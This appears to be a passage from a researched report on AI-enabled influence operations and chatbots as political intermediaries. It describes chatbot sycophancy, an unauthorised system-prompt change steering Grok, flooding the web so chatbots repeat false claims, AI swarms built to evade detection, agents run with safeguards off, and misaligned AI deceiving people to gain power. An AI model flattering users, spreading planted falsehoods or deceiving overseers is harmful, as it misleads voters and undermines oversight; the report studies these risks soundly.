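A third operation used scholars' reputations without their permission. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community in Israel, and its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles checked on the site were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran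 on Borrowed Reputations* reports that UNICEF denied the institute's claim of a partnership. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Most of the posts reached few people.

An operation can also aim to start a conversation without convincing anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and try instead to change what they talk about. They discuss a study in which Linvill, Patrick Warren and colleagues traced stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, fabricated by the Russian campaign Storm-1516, from social media to Google searches. In Zaller's terms, a search shows that somebody has received a story, but they may be looking it up because they doubt it. Chatbots can also spread false stories by repeating them,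 as happened with a fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas.

### How far the operations spread

Researchers often compare influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo now investigates influence operations for OpenAI. The scale in Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* has six categories, which depend on where an operation's material has spread:

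1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads in several communities across several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Prominent people, such as celebrities or political candidates, repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

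OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, as BTW Media's *OpenAI thwarts 5 covert influence operations using AI models* recounts. OpenAI put none of them above Category 2. In June 2026, it gave a 1 and a 2 to two China-linked campaigns, one of which opposed new data centres in the United States. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI, which wants to build data centres, is not a neutral party on that subject. Later cases in 2026 varied more:

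| Operation | What carried the message | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, for paying clients | About 70 invented news sites and more than 300 fake X accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
| Turkish technology company, on Malaysian politics | About 1,000 fake X accounts and an invented news site | 2 | Anthropic |
| Burke Institute | An invented institute that used real scholars' names, with its own social media accounts | Low 3 | OpenAI |
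| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | 3 | Anthropic |
| Radio Lengo Songo | A working radio station and local news outlets | 4 | Anthropic |
| Bogus Bylines | Editors of small and medium-sized outlets | 4 | Johnson |
| Dark Clark | Unwitting researchers, schools, journalists and a politician | 5 | Johnson |

The French agency's articles are the clearest example of mass-produced text with nobody to spread it. Its network published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible reaction from real people. But Anthropic caught the network before it could build an audience.

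The operations with the highest ratings in the table all went through people or organisations with audiences of their own, but Nimmo's definitions guarantee part of this pattern. An operation rises to Category 4 or 5 when journalists or prominent people repeat its material. A network of fake accounts that persuaded a million people directly, and had no other effect, would stay in Category 3. The ratings therefore can't show that trusted people are necessary.

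The companies' estimates of who saw the material are better evidence. OpenAI found that campaigns focused on placing false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the material by radio or television. Both findings support the view that an operation without its own audience has to go through someone who has one. They are weaker evidence about trust, since people can listen to a state radio station without believing much of what they hear.

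A high rating also doesn't mean that an operation changed anyone's mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in people's behaviour. This is practical because they can rate an operation on the day they find it. But SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened anyway, and none of the ratings include that comparison. Dark Clark's rating partly reflects fact-checks and official denials. A denial brings a false claim to more people while telling them that it is false, so on balance it could increase or reduce belief in the claim.

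It is also too early to conclude from the change between 2024 and 2026 that AI has made influence operations much better. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Dark Clark owed most of its success to people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026), who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, thinks that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

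### Faking a community

A manipulator who cannot hire or deceive trusted people could try to invent them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI-controlled accounts could work together to do this. They define a malicious swarm as a group of such accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they posted nearly identical messages on a schedule.

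Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to map online communities, join them with suitable personas, and introduce the same view in many of them at once. The accounts would also like one another's posts. To members, it would look as if unconnected people had all reached the same conclusion. People often go by what their peers seem to think more than by the evidence, and this usually works because a crowd of independent people is hard to fool. Here, members would mistake one operator's view, posted from a thousand accounts, for the views of a thousand people.

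A swarm could overcome the limit that complex contagion places on a single persuasive chatbot by supplying the several contacts that people need to see. These contacts may not need to be people they already know, since Centola's "health buddies" influenced one another even though they were strangers.

The threshold model Watts and Dodds used gives a sense of how many accounts this could take. Suppose someone in an online group listens to 50 other members, all of whom oppose a basic income, and will start to support it once 18 percent of the people they listen to do. A swarm would need to get them to listen to 11 fake members too, because 11 out of 61 is just over 18 percent. The same 11 accounts could influence everyone else in the group who listens to them, so taking over a small, close community would need few accounts per person. But the model assumes the 18 percent figure, and nobody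 has measured a real threshold for an opinion like this. Most people also listen to relatives and colleagues, whom a swarm cannot easily outnumber.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could work at the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often starts, without holding central or influential positions. This fits the simulations by Watts and Dodds, in which easily persuaded people who knew one another mattered more than the best-connected tenth of people.

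Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments respond, and note that some trends could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified news outlets. Some of what they forecast already exists. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. According to US officials, agents handled every stage of the campaigns, including coordinating the messages. So AI agents can now coordinate accounts across platforms with little supervision, but Frenkel and colleagues describe the campaigns as crude.

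There is also some evidence that fake accounts are getting better at passing for people. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X have started to behave more like humans, partly to avoid detection. According to a Lawfare podcast summary, internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that builds psychological profiles and generates personas, but a company may exaggerate what its own product can do.

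The most direct imitation of a trusted person came from an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Anthropic found that the operators had cloned a real activist's account and used the clone to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. These contacts probably had years of reasons to trust messages under the activist's name. But people who know the activist well could also notice an impostor's mistakes, or expose the impostor by phoning the real activist.

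Invented characters can also attract their own followers. Aitana López, a pink-haired model that a Barcelona agency created with AI in 2023, has hundreds of thousands of followers on Instagram. The agency says openly that she is artificial, and people who enjoy her pictures may not care about her political views. Some of the Telegram channels connected to the Burke Institute posed as local outlets, with AI-generated logos. They generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, although many of those followers could also be fake. These cases show that an artificial source can get an audience, but not that the audience trusts it on a contested subject.

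### The Zurich experiment

The closest test of AI personas in a real community was a secret experiment on Reddit by University of Zurich researchers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people award a mark called a delta to a reply that changes their mind. The comments came from accounts that posed as ordinary users.

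Some accounts claimed experiences that would give them authority on the subject. One posed as a male rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers tested generic replies, replies in the style of the forum's successful comments, and replies tailored to the person who wrote the post. For the tailored replies, they used another model to guess that person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

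In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Tailored replies did barely better than generic ones, which agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personal information adds little.

The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and nobody had consented to take part. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The researchers told critics that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, and that they had read every comment before posting it to check that it was not harmful. When the moderators told the forum's members in April 2025, many were furious, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers decided not to publish,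 so other scientists never got a full paper they could use to check the striking result.

The comparison with human users probably overstates the AI's persuasiveness, because many people on Reddit spend only a minute on a reply. Everyone who posted had also asked for counterarguments, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI could get people to listen. The researchers did not randomise the invented biographies, so nobody knows whether the AI posing as a counsellor was persuasive because of the claimed job or because of a good argument. The second explanation would support the bypass view.

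The experiment does show that AI accounts can take part in a suspicious, argumentative community for months without its members exposing them, which is one of the abilities a swarm would need. But the accounts did not pretend to agree with one another, so the experiment did not test whether a fake consensus persuades people.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

People have worried about fake accounts since the 2016 US presidential election, when Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to pose as Americans on Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (Eady et al., 2023) surveyed almost 1,500 Americans during the campaign and again after the vote, and combined their answers with data on which posts could have appeared in each person's Twitter feed.

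One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans were the most exposed, and most of them needed no persuading to vote for Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant could have seen about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.

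The IRA accounted for 4 of the about 145 posts a day from these three sources, far too few to make its view look like a consensus. Like other failed bot campaigns, this one is compatible with all four views.

The study has limits as evidence about AI. A survey of this size could miss an effect of a fraction of a percentage point, and it covered only Twitter, although the IRA was also active on Facebook and Instagram. Schroeder and colleagues add that the IRA wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty too, and argue that AI can remove the limits on cost and speed that come with human staff. That would help with volume, but the 1 percent figure suggests that the bigger problem was who saw the posts. To reach more people, a swarm would have to get into communities that the IRA never entered.

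### Successes that nobody detects

Every operation in the table was caught. If successful operations are harder to catch, the public record makes influence operations look less effective than they are. Suppose investigators caught 20 operations, of which 2 worked. If a successful operation is only a fifth as likely to be caught as a failed one, there were actually 10 successes for every 18 failures, so the true success rate is 10 out of 28, or 36 percent instead of 10 percent.

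Several of the cases support this worry. Linvill thinks Dark Clark's operators helped expose themselves by having ChatGPT do their paperwork. Their staff had not realised who they were working for. Anthropic can see an operation while someone is building it with Claude, but it cannot follow the operation directly once it goes live, and it cannot see operations that use models people download and run on their own computers. Frenkel and colleagues found that the autonomous campaigns used such models, usually with the safeguards turned off.

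*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the Breakout Scale is also a poor tool for operations that don't seek a wide audience. If an operation privately wins over a few editors or officials, there may be nothing on social media to count. OpenAI had this problem with a campaign that included an outlet called Focus Lens News. It rated the campaign's public side a low 2, but had too little evidence to assess its covert work, which included attempts to manipulate people directly.

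Success can make an operation easier to find, though, because a false story that spreads widely attracts fact-checkers and journalists. The successes that stay hidden are therefore more likely to be ones that drew little attention. Operators also exaggerate, so even a secret record of successes would need checking. OpenAI found that Dark Clark's staff in Russia had taken credit for events they did not cause. If a hidden campaign swayed a large share of a population, the effect should still appear in polls or election results, even if nobody could say who was responsible. The objection is strongest for small shifts in opinion and for operations aimed at a few well-placed people.

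## Chatbots as trusted go-betweens

People who run influence operations look for a source their audience already listens to, and for some people that source is now a chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one evening in September 2026 going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT instead of a friend or relative. He already used it to plan meals and look for jobs.

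ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. A well-informed neighbour might have offered similar help. If many people come to rely on chatbots like this, step 3 of the necessity argument fails, because people no longer trust only humans and their institutions. A manipulator would also have a new kind of intermediary to work through.

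### The jobs of an opinion leader

In the two-step flow, opinion leaders followed the news more closely than their neighbours. They chose what to pass on, explained what it meant and vouched for it by repeating it. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers 45 countries and territories, finds that people who get news from chatbots ask them for all of this. About 35 percent of these users get the latest news from a chatbot, 34 percent have it summarise stories, and 42 percent ask follow-up questions to get explanations. The 33 percent who ask whether a news source is reliable give the chatbot some influence over which other intermediaries they trust.

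*IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026), a French essay comparing chatbots with Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders, attributes the influence of friends and relatives to people's wish to fit in with their group. A chatbot doesn't belong to anyone's social circle, so people don't need to agree with it to fit in. Chatbots could therefore take over the informational part of an opinion leader's role more easily than the social part. Their influence would matter most for unfamiliar policies and obscure candidates, and least for an uprising, where people need to know who else is taking part.

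Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, and Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that pushes people further the way they already lean, making them more confident without necessarily teaching them anything. Bennett and Manheim thought human opinion leaders had also become more likely to reinforce people's existing views. Unless somebody steers it, an intermediary like this strengthens opinions more than it changes them.

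### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Far fewer use them for politics, though estimates depend heavily on the question. In mid-October 2026, 8 percent of adults told Pew they were using chatbots to find information about the elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That is roughly 20 million people. Caucus AI, a company that studies what chatbots tell voters, published a May poll of registered voters in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). In it, 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The figure was 62 percent for conversations with friends, family or colleagues and 68 percent for news articles.

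The highest estimate is that 25 percent of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. It comes from Cameron Hickey, who runs the National Conference on Citizenship, and is quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report. All three figures could be right, since a person who asked about one candidate months ago counts towards the 25 percent but might not count towards the 8 percent.

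Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide between 2025 and 2026, the Reuters Institute found, but only 1 percent of people call them their main source. Press Gazette (2026) reports from the same survey that use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States. In a Pew survey that Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes, 1 percent of Americans said they would go to a chatbot first when a big story breaks, 5 percent would ask family, friends or acquaintances, and 36 percent would go to their preferred news organisation.

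Undecided voters, whom a persuader most wants to reach, are among the least likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. In the poll by Caucus AI, 9 percent of them expected to do so, compared with 15 percent of Democratic voters and 17 percent of Republican voters. The Reuters Institute found that 18 percent of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day.

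The people who follow the news most closely are also the most like the opinion leaders of Erie County. If they pass on what they learn from a chatbot, it could influence many people who never use one, which would add a step before the usual two steps. As one sign of this, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 7.9 percent of Americans in a March poll said they used chatbots to gather information to win an argument. These people may not be opinion leaders, but they are repeating what a chatbot told them.

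Many people also get answers from AI without choosing to. In the Caucus AI poll, 62 percent expected to look up candidates on Google, which shows AI summaries above some of its results. Nobody knows how many political searches produce these summaries.

### Trust in words and in practice

Chatbots come last when Americans rate their sources. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, asked about 15 sources of information on the government, including these:

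| Source | Get information from it at least once a day | Trust it a great deal or quite a bit |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 42% | 12% |
| National TV news | 35% | 22% |
| YouTube and other video platforms | 31% | 12% |
| Public TV or radio | 19% | 27% |
| National newspapers | 19% | 20% |
| Podcasts | 14% | 10% |
| AI chatbots | 11% | 7% |

The poll has no category for creators, but podcasts, video platforms and social media are rough substitutes, and people trust these only slightly more than chatbots. On a similar question, only 12 percent said they would be very likely to consider something factual because friends and family think it is true, compared with 9 percent if an AI had verified it and 49 percent if scientists had.

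Low stated trust doesn't rule out influence, since the turnout experiments show that friends still influence people. The table supports this too, as people use social media more than any other source listed but trust it much less than television news. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When AP-NORC asked how often information is factual, 16 percent said chatbots' results always or often are, nearly as many as the 18 percent who said so of media reporting.

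The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them, compared with 17 percent of non-users. Among the public, 37 percent trust most news most of the time. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them, or trust may grow with use, and a single survey cannot separate the two. But about half of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and only 24 percent find it easy to tell what is true, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

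How people act on a chatbot's answer matters more than whether they use chatbots or say they trust them. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 38 to 44 percent of participants switched a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI, with the share varying across versions that differed in warmth and in how far they tailored their answers. People who thought the AI was competent were more likely to rely on it, while other kinds of trust made no detectable difference. This resembles the trust Mercier describes in a friend who is good with computers.

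People seem less willing to rely on chatbots when deciding how to vote. In the March poll, 59 to 67 percent of each group of Republicans, Democrats and independents said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, with independents the most reluctant. But Verasight reports that 48 percent of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable with it. None of these studies measured how many voters followed a chatbot's recommendation, which is the most important figure for an election.

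### Assistants that remember and companions that care

The replacement view predicts that people will trust an assistant more as they use it for months, especially if it knows them well. When Velez and colleagues had people use a new chatbot for four weeks, average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which makes such assistants, tested whether it matters how much a chatbot knows about its user. In their five-day study, *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and the third's knew nothing about them.

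Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. Each measure rose by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per session, at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated contact seems to have mattered more than personal information about the user. If this holds over longer periods, a company could gain its users' confidence without detailed files on them, as long as they kept coming back.

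By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Two of the groups had also become less comfortable asking people, but the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire had not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that reciting facts from a form made this chatbot seem more like a machine, and so less of a substitute for a person.

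These results don't show that chatbots have political influence. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so the study can't compare them with people who didn't, and some of the change may come from getting used to the format. Someone may also prefer to discuss a quarrel with a chatbot because it won't gossip, without thinking it gives better advice. People whose chatbot remembered them revealed more about themselves as the days passed, and there was some sign that they accepted more of its plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones.

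Research on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, provides some longer-term evidence. Akbulut and colleagues summarise a study of the companion app Replika in which people came to feel close to the chatbot and emotionally safe with it. In another experiment they describe, access to earlier conversations made people see an AI more as a friend and less as a tool, but not as more likeable. Repeated flattering advice from AI has also affected how satisfied people are with their social lives. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicted that a companion could change its user's politics, but none of this work shows that, so this part of the replacement view remains largely untested.

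RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary, recounts that supporters of an Islamic State affiliate objected when a sympathetic media channel introduced AI-generated newsreaders. The commentary concludes that technology often "needs a human face to be believed". But these supporters had strong religious and political reasons to care who was speaking to them, and a newsreader doesn't perform tasks for its audience as an assistant does.

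### Changing the instructions

The company that runs a chatbot can steer it most directly. In May 2025, Grok brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" against South Africa's white minority. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The company said it would publish these instructions and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

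If xAI's explanation is correct, one person with the right access changed what its chatbot could tell an enormous audience, without the company's approval. An owner, a government or a hacker could use the same method. Someone working through human intermediaries would have to give new instructions to thousands of opinion leaders and hope that none objected.

The episode was also a clumsy failure. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot risks detection and lower use if it raises a subject unprompted, and their own, subtler version changed few minds. But a company could wait until users raise a subject, then favour some sources or arguments over others. Johnson went through every race on his ballot, so a slanted chatbot would not have needed to bring any of them up.

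### Filling what chatbots read

Outsiders can steer a chatbot without access to its instructions. Early chatbots relied on what they had learned in training, but current ones search the web to answer questions about recent events. Anyone who publishes online can therefore try to get their claims into the answers.

In Texas, a Russian operation got chatbots to repeat a false claim, whether or not that was its aim. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, the group behind the fabricated stories about Zelenskyy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the next morning,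 Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI summaries in Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The search summary cited pages that didn't mention the accusation.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much broader audience. The point about authority is convincing, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour is often trying to check it. The point about reach is less certain, because the article gives no figure for how many people asked, and it may have been far fewer than the 850,000 who saw the video.

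A longer dispute over whether anyone can deliberately plant claims in chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but get few human visitors, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time.

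Alyukov and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* When they questioned four chatbots, only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning. They attributed these answers to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. In their view, the Pravda network fills these gaps but doesn't outweigh better sources where those exist. NewsGuard's results probably differed in large part because it asked about specific false stories, and some of its prompts imitated people who already believed them or wanted to spread them.

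A later test fits the data-void explanation. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the error (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*). But the attack happened in June, so journalists had had two months to report who was responsible.

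The data-void explanation is only partly reassuring, because a manipulator can create a void by inventing an accusation that nothing published yet contradicts. Flooding the web with articles may do little on a subject that newspapers cover every day, but a single new lie can work for a day or so, which is long enough if people are already voting.

Huo reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, which matters because many people see those summaries when they try to check a story. In the AP-NORC poll, 37 percent of Americans said they would first check news about the midterms with an internet search, compared with 5 percent who would ask a friend or family member and 4 percent who would ask a chatbot.

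### Candidates who court chatbots

Politicians have started to treat chatbots much as they treat newspaper editors. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom voters should support, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd added a page of questions and answers about himself to his website, and the chatbot then recommended him.

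Lloyd had taken advice from CampSight, a tool launched in June by the progressive group Run for Something. Jordan Haines, its chief technology officer, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines has a tool to promote. One reversed recommendation is also weak evidence, because chatbots can answer the same question differently from day to day. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that the models' unpredictability makes the process very hard to control.

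New information can reach chatbots quickly. The New York Times reports that text the company Caucus AI added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later. When the company asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, all three cited her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom."

Some consultants propose much more than updating a website. Visigent, a Texas firm, prepared a plan for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. According to The Jerusalem Post, the plan was to publish hundreds of policy pages, buy placements on sites that chatbots often cite, post on Reddit, and revise the material until the chatbots' answers matched Minogue's platform. Such services cost from a few hundred dollars a month to tens of thousands. According to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026), Reuters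 did not establish that Minogue's campaign adopted the plan.

A campaign that publishes an honest account of its policies is engaged in ordinary persuasion, and it probably makes chatbots more accurate. Paid placements are closer to manipulation, because a voter may mistake a chatbot's answer for an independent judgement when it draws on a page the campaign paid for. An editor might refuse the placement or label it as an advertisement, but the chatbot's summary may leave out the label.

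Courting should work best in small races, where less has been written about the candidates. False claims spread best in data voids for the same reason. A presidential candidate can't outweigh everything others have written about them, but in a state legislative primary, a candidate's own website may be a large part of the information available. People also turn to chatbots for help with these races. Several voters told NPR they rely on them for the lower part of the ballot, which gets little news coverage.

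### What limits the steering

Competition between providers protects people from a company that slants its own chatbot. Most people who didn't use Grok never saw its claims about South Africa, and anyone who saw them could ask another chatbot. Competition helps much less when outsiders supply the material, because rival chatbots draw on the same web. Gemini and Copilot come from different companies but repeated the same accusation against Talarico on the same morning.

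Outside audits can catch both kinds of steering. The New York Times reports that before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI-generated answers to questions about the vote were inaccurate. Some included made-up candidates or financial scandals. Before the American midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to voters' common questions, though accuracy was improving. France has a presidential election due in April 2027, and Badouard writes that regulators there and in the rest of Europe are hiring specialists to develop their own audits.

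Audits of this kind find factual errors more easily than a slant made of true statements. They also usually use fresh accounts. A chatbot that remembers its users may give different answers to someone with a year of past conversations. Auditors could build up conversation histories on test accounts, but they would need many accounts to cover different kinds of user. An audit that takes a week is also too slow for a claim like the one about Talarico.

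Fear of losing users may restrain a company more than audits do. The Reuters Institute found that, across countries, trust and use for news are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. It suggests that people choose to get news from a chatbot but come across it by accident on social media. A chatbot with a reputation for bias could therefore lose its news audience quickly. But people might keep using it for recipes and code, and so still see its answers when a political question comes up.

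Anthropic's usage data and the eight-week field experiment showed that this happens rarely. That limits a campaign less than a company trying to push a message year-round, because the campaign's subject is on the ballot and voters ask about it in the weeks when the answer could affect their vote.

### One source for hundreds of millions

Defenders of the replacement view reply that even if a chatbot persuades each person less than a friend would, it can advise hundreds of millions of people individually, which no human opinion leader has ever done. Friends and local leaders are wrong in different directions, so many of their errors cancel out across a country, while a shared chatbot's errors all push people in the same direction.

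A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each intermediary pushes its followers' views in a random direction, typically by s percentage points, and that all have equally large followings. If there are n of them and they lean independently of one another, the typical push on the whole population is

> s ÷ √n

With 10,000 opinion leaders and s at 1 point, the population moves by about 0.01 points. If one chatbot replaces them all, the population moves by a full point, even though no follower is easier to persuade. With four equally popular chatbots that lean independently, it moves by half a point.

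Human opinion leaders are not independent, though, because they watch the same television channels and belong to the same parties. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the typical push becomes

> s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

When the correlation ρ between opinion leaders is 0.25, 10,000 of them move the population by about half a point, as much as four independent chatbots. The reply therefore exaggerates the contrast with the past, when a few television networks or one state broadcaster supplied most of what opinion leaders passed on. Chatbots are not independent of one another either, and four with the same correlation would move the population by about 0.66 points.

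Chatbots also differ from broadcasters in that their answers are private and vary slightly between users. When a television channel slants its news, its rivals can watch and complain. In their 1948 paper, Lazarsfeld and Merton said that media persuasion could work if nobody put the opposite case. A chatbot can create that condition within a conversation, even when many other views are available elsewhere. For now, most users do encounter those views, since so few people rely on chatbots as their main source of news.

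A shared source is also easier to correct. Google can remove a false claim about a candidate from its summaries for everyone at once, while nobody can retract a rumour that ten thousand people have repeated to their friends. But the company has as much power to introduce an error as to remove one, so users have to trust it to try to be accurate.

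## Whether a catastrophe would need a mass audience

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns audiences of thousands or millions. People who worry about persuasive AI often fear something worse than a bad election result, such as a dictatorship nobody can remove, or humans losing control of AI. Some of these outcomes would require an AI to influence most of a population, but others might require it to influence only ten people, or even one.

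### Two early accounts

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the AI forecaster Kokotajlo described software that could make people much easier to persuade before AI became generally capable. Some tools would work out which message suits which person, and others would choose what people read. A "coach" would follow a conversation and tell its user what to say next, so the listener would still hear the message from a human they might already trust. Kokotajlo feared that political and religious movements would use these tools to win converts and keep their own members from leaving. The world would then have fewer and stronger ideologies, and people would reason together less well just when they had to deal with dangerous technology.

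Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and moderate damage, but argued that small improvements matter, such as one that makes an idea spread 10 percent more readily. How much this adds depends on how well the idea already spreads. Suppose the AI persuades 1,000 people directly, and everyone who changes their mind persuades 0.5 others on average. A 10 percent rise to 0.55 then increases the total number of people persuaded from 2,000 to about 2,220. If each person already persuades 0.9 others, a 10 percent rise to 0.99 increases the total from 10,000 to 100,000.

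The 2021 essay that predicted persuasive companions and assistants describes a similar danger. Ideologies now lose members, and they change as parents pass them on imperfectly. The author thought AI could prevent much of this, so that the beliefs promoted hardest would win, whether or not they were true. Parents afraid of other people's AI would let their children hear only from their own side. Society could split into groups too isolated to cooperate, or a dictatorship could last because it controlled what people believed.

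That route needs an enormous audience. In the essay's pessimistic scenario, nearly all teenagers have tried an AI companion within five years, and 30 percent of young single people talk to one regularly. Kokotajlo's version could do harm with a much smaller audience. Kokotajlo thought it would be almost as bad if reasoning got worse only among people working on AI risks and those they hoped to influence.

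Neither author was sure that persuasion was a leading danger. Kokotajlo gave 5 percent odds that it mattered more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The 2021 essay puts the threat from persuasion at about a tenth of the threat from misaligned AI. Its author expected nearly all misaligned AI scenarios to involve some deception too, though an AI seeking power for itself would not have to deceive everyone.

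### How many people have to go along

| Who has to be persuaded | Example | Protection from AI's limited reach |
|---|---|---|
| A majority that votes or complies | A population accepts a dictatorship | Strong, unless the persuader already controls the media |
| A committed minority | A movement acts on an AI's behalf | Partial, because an AI can look for unusually willing people |
| A handful of officials, executives or overseers | A government or company makes a disastrous decision | Weak, because these people may already use the AI at work |

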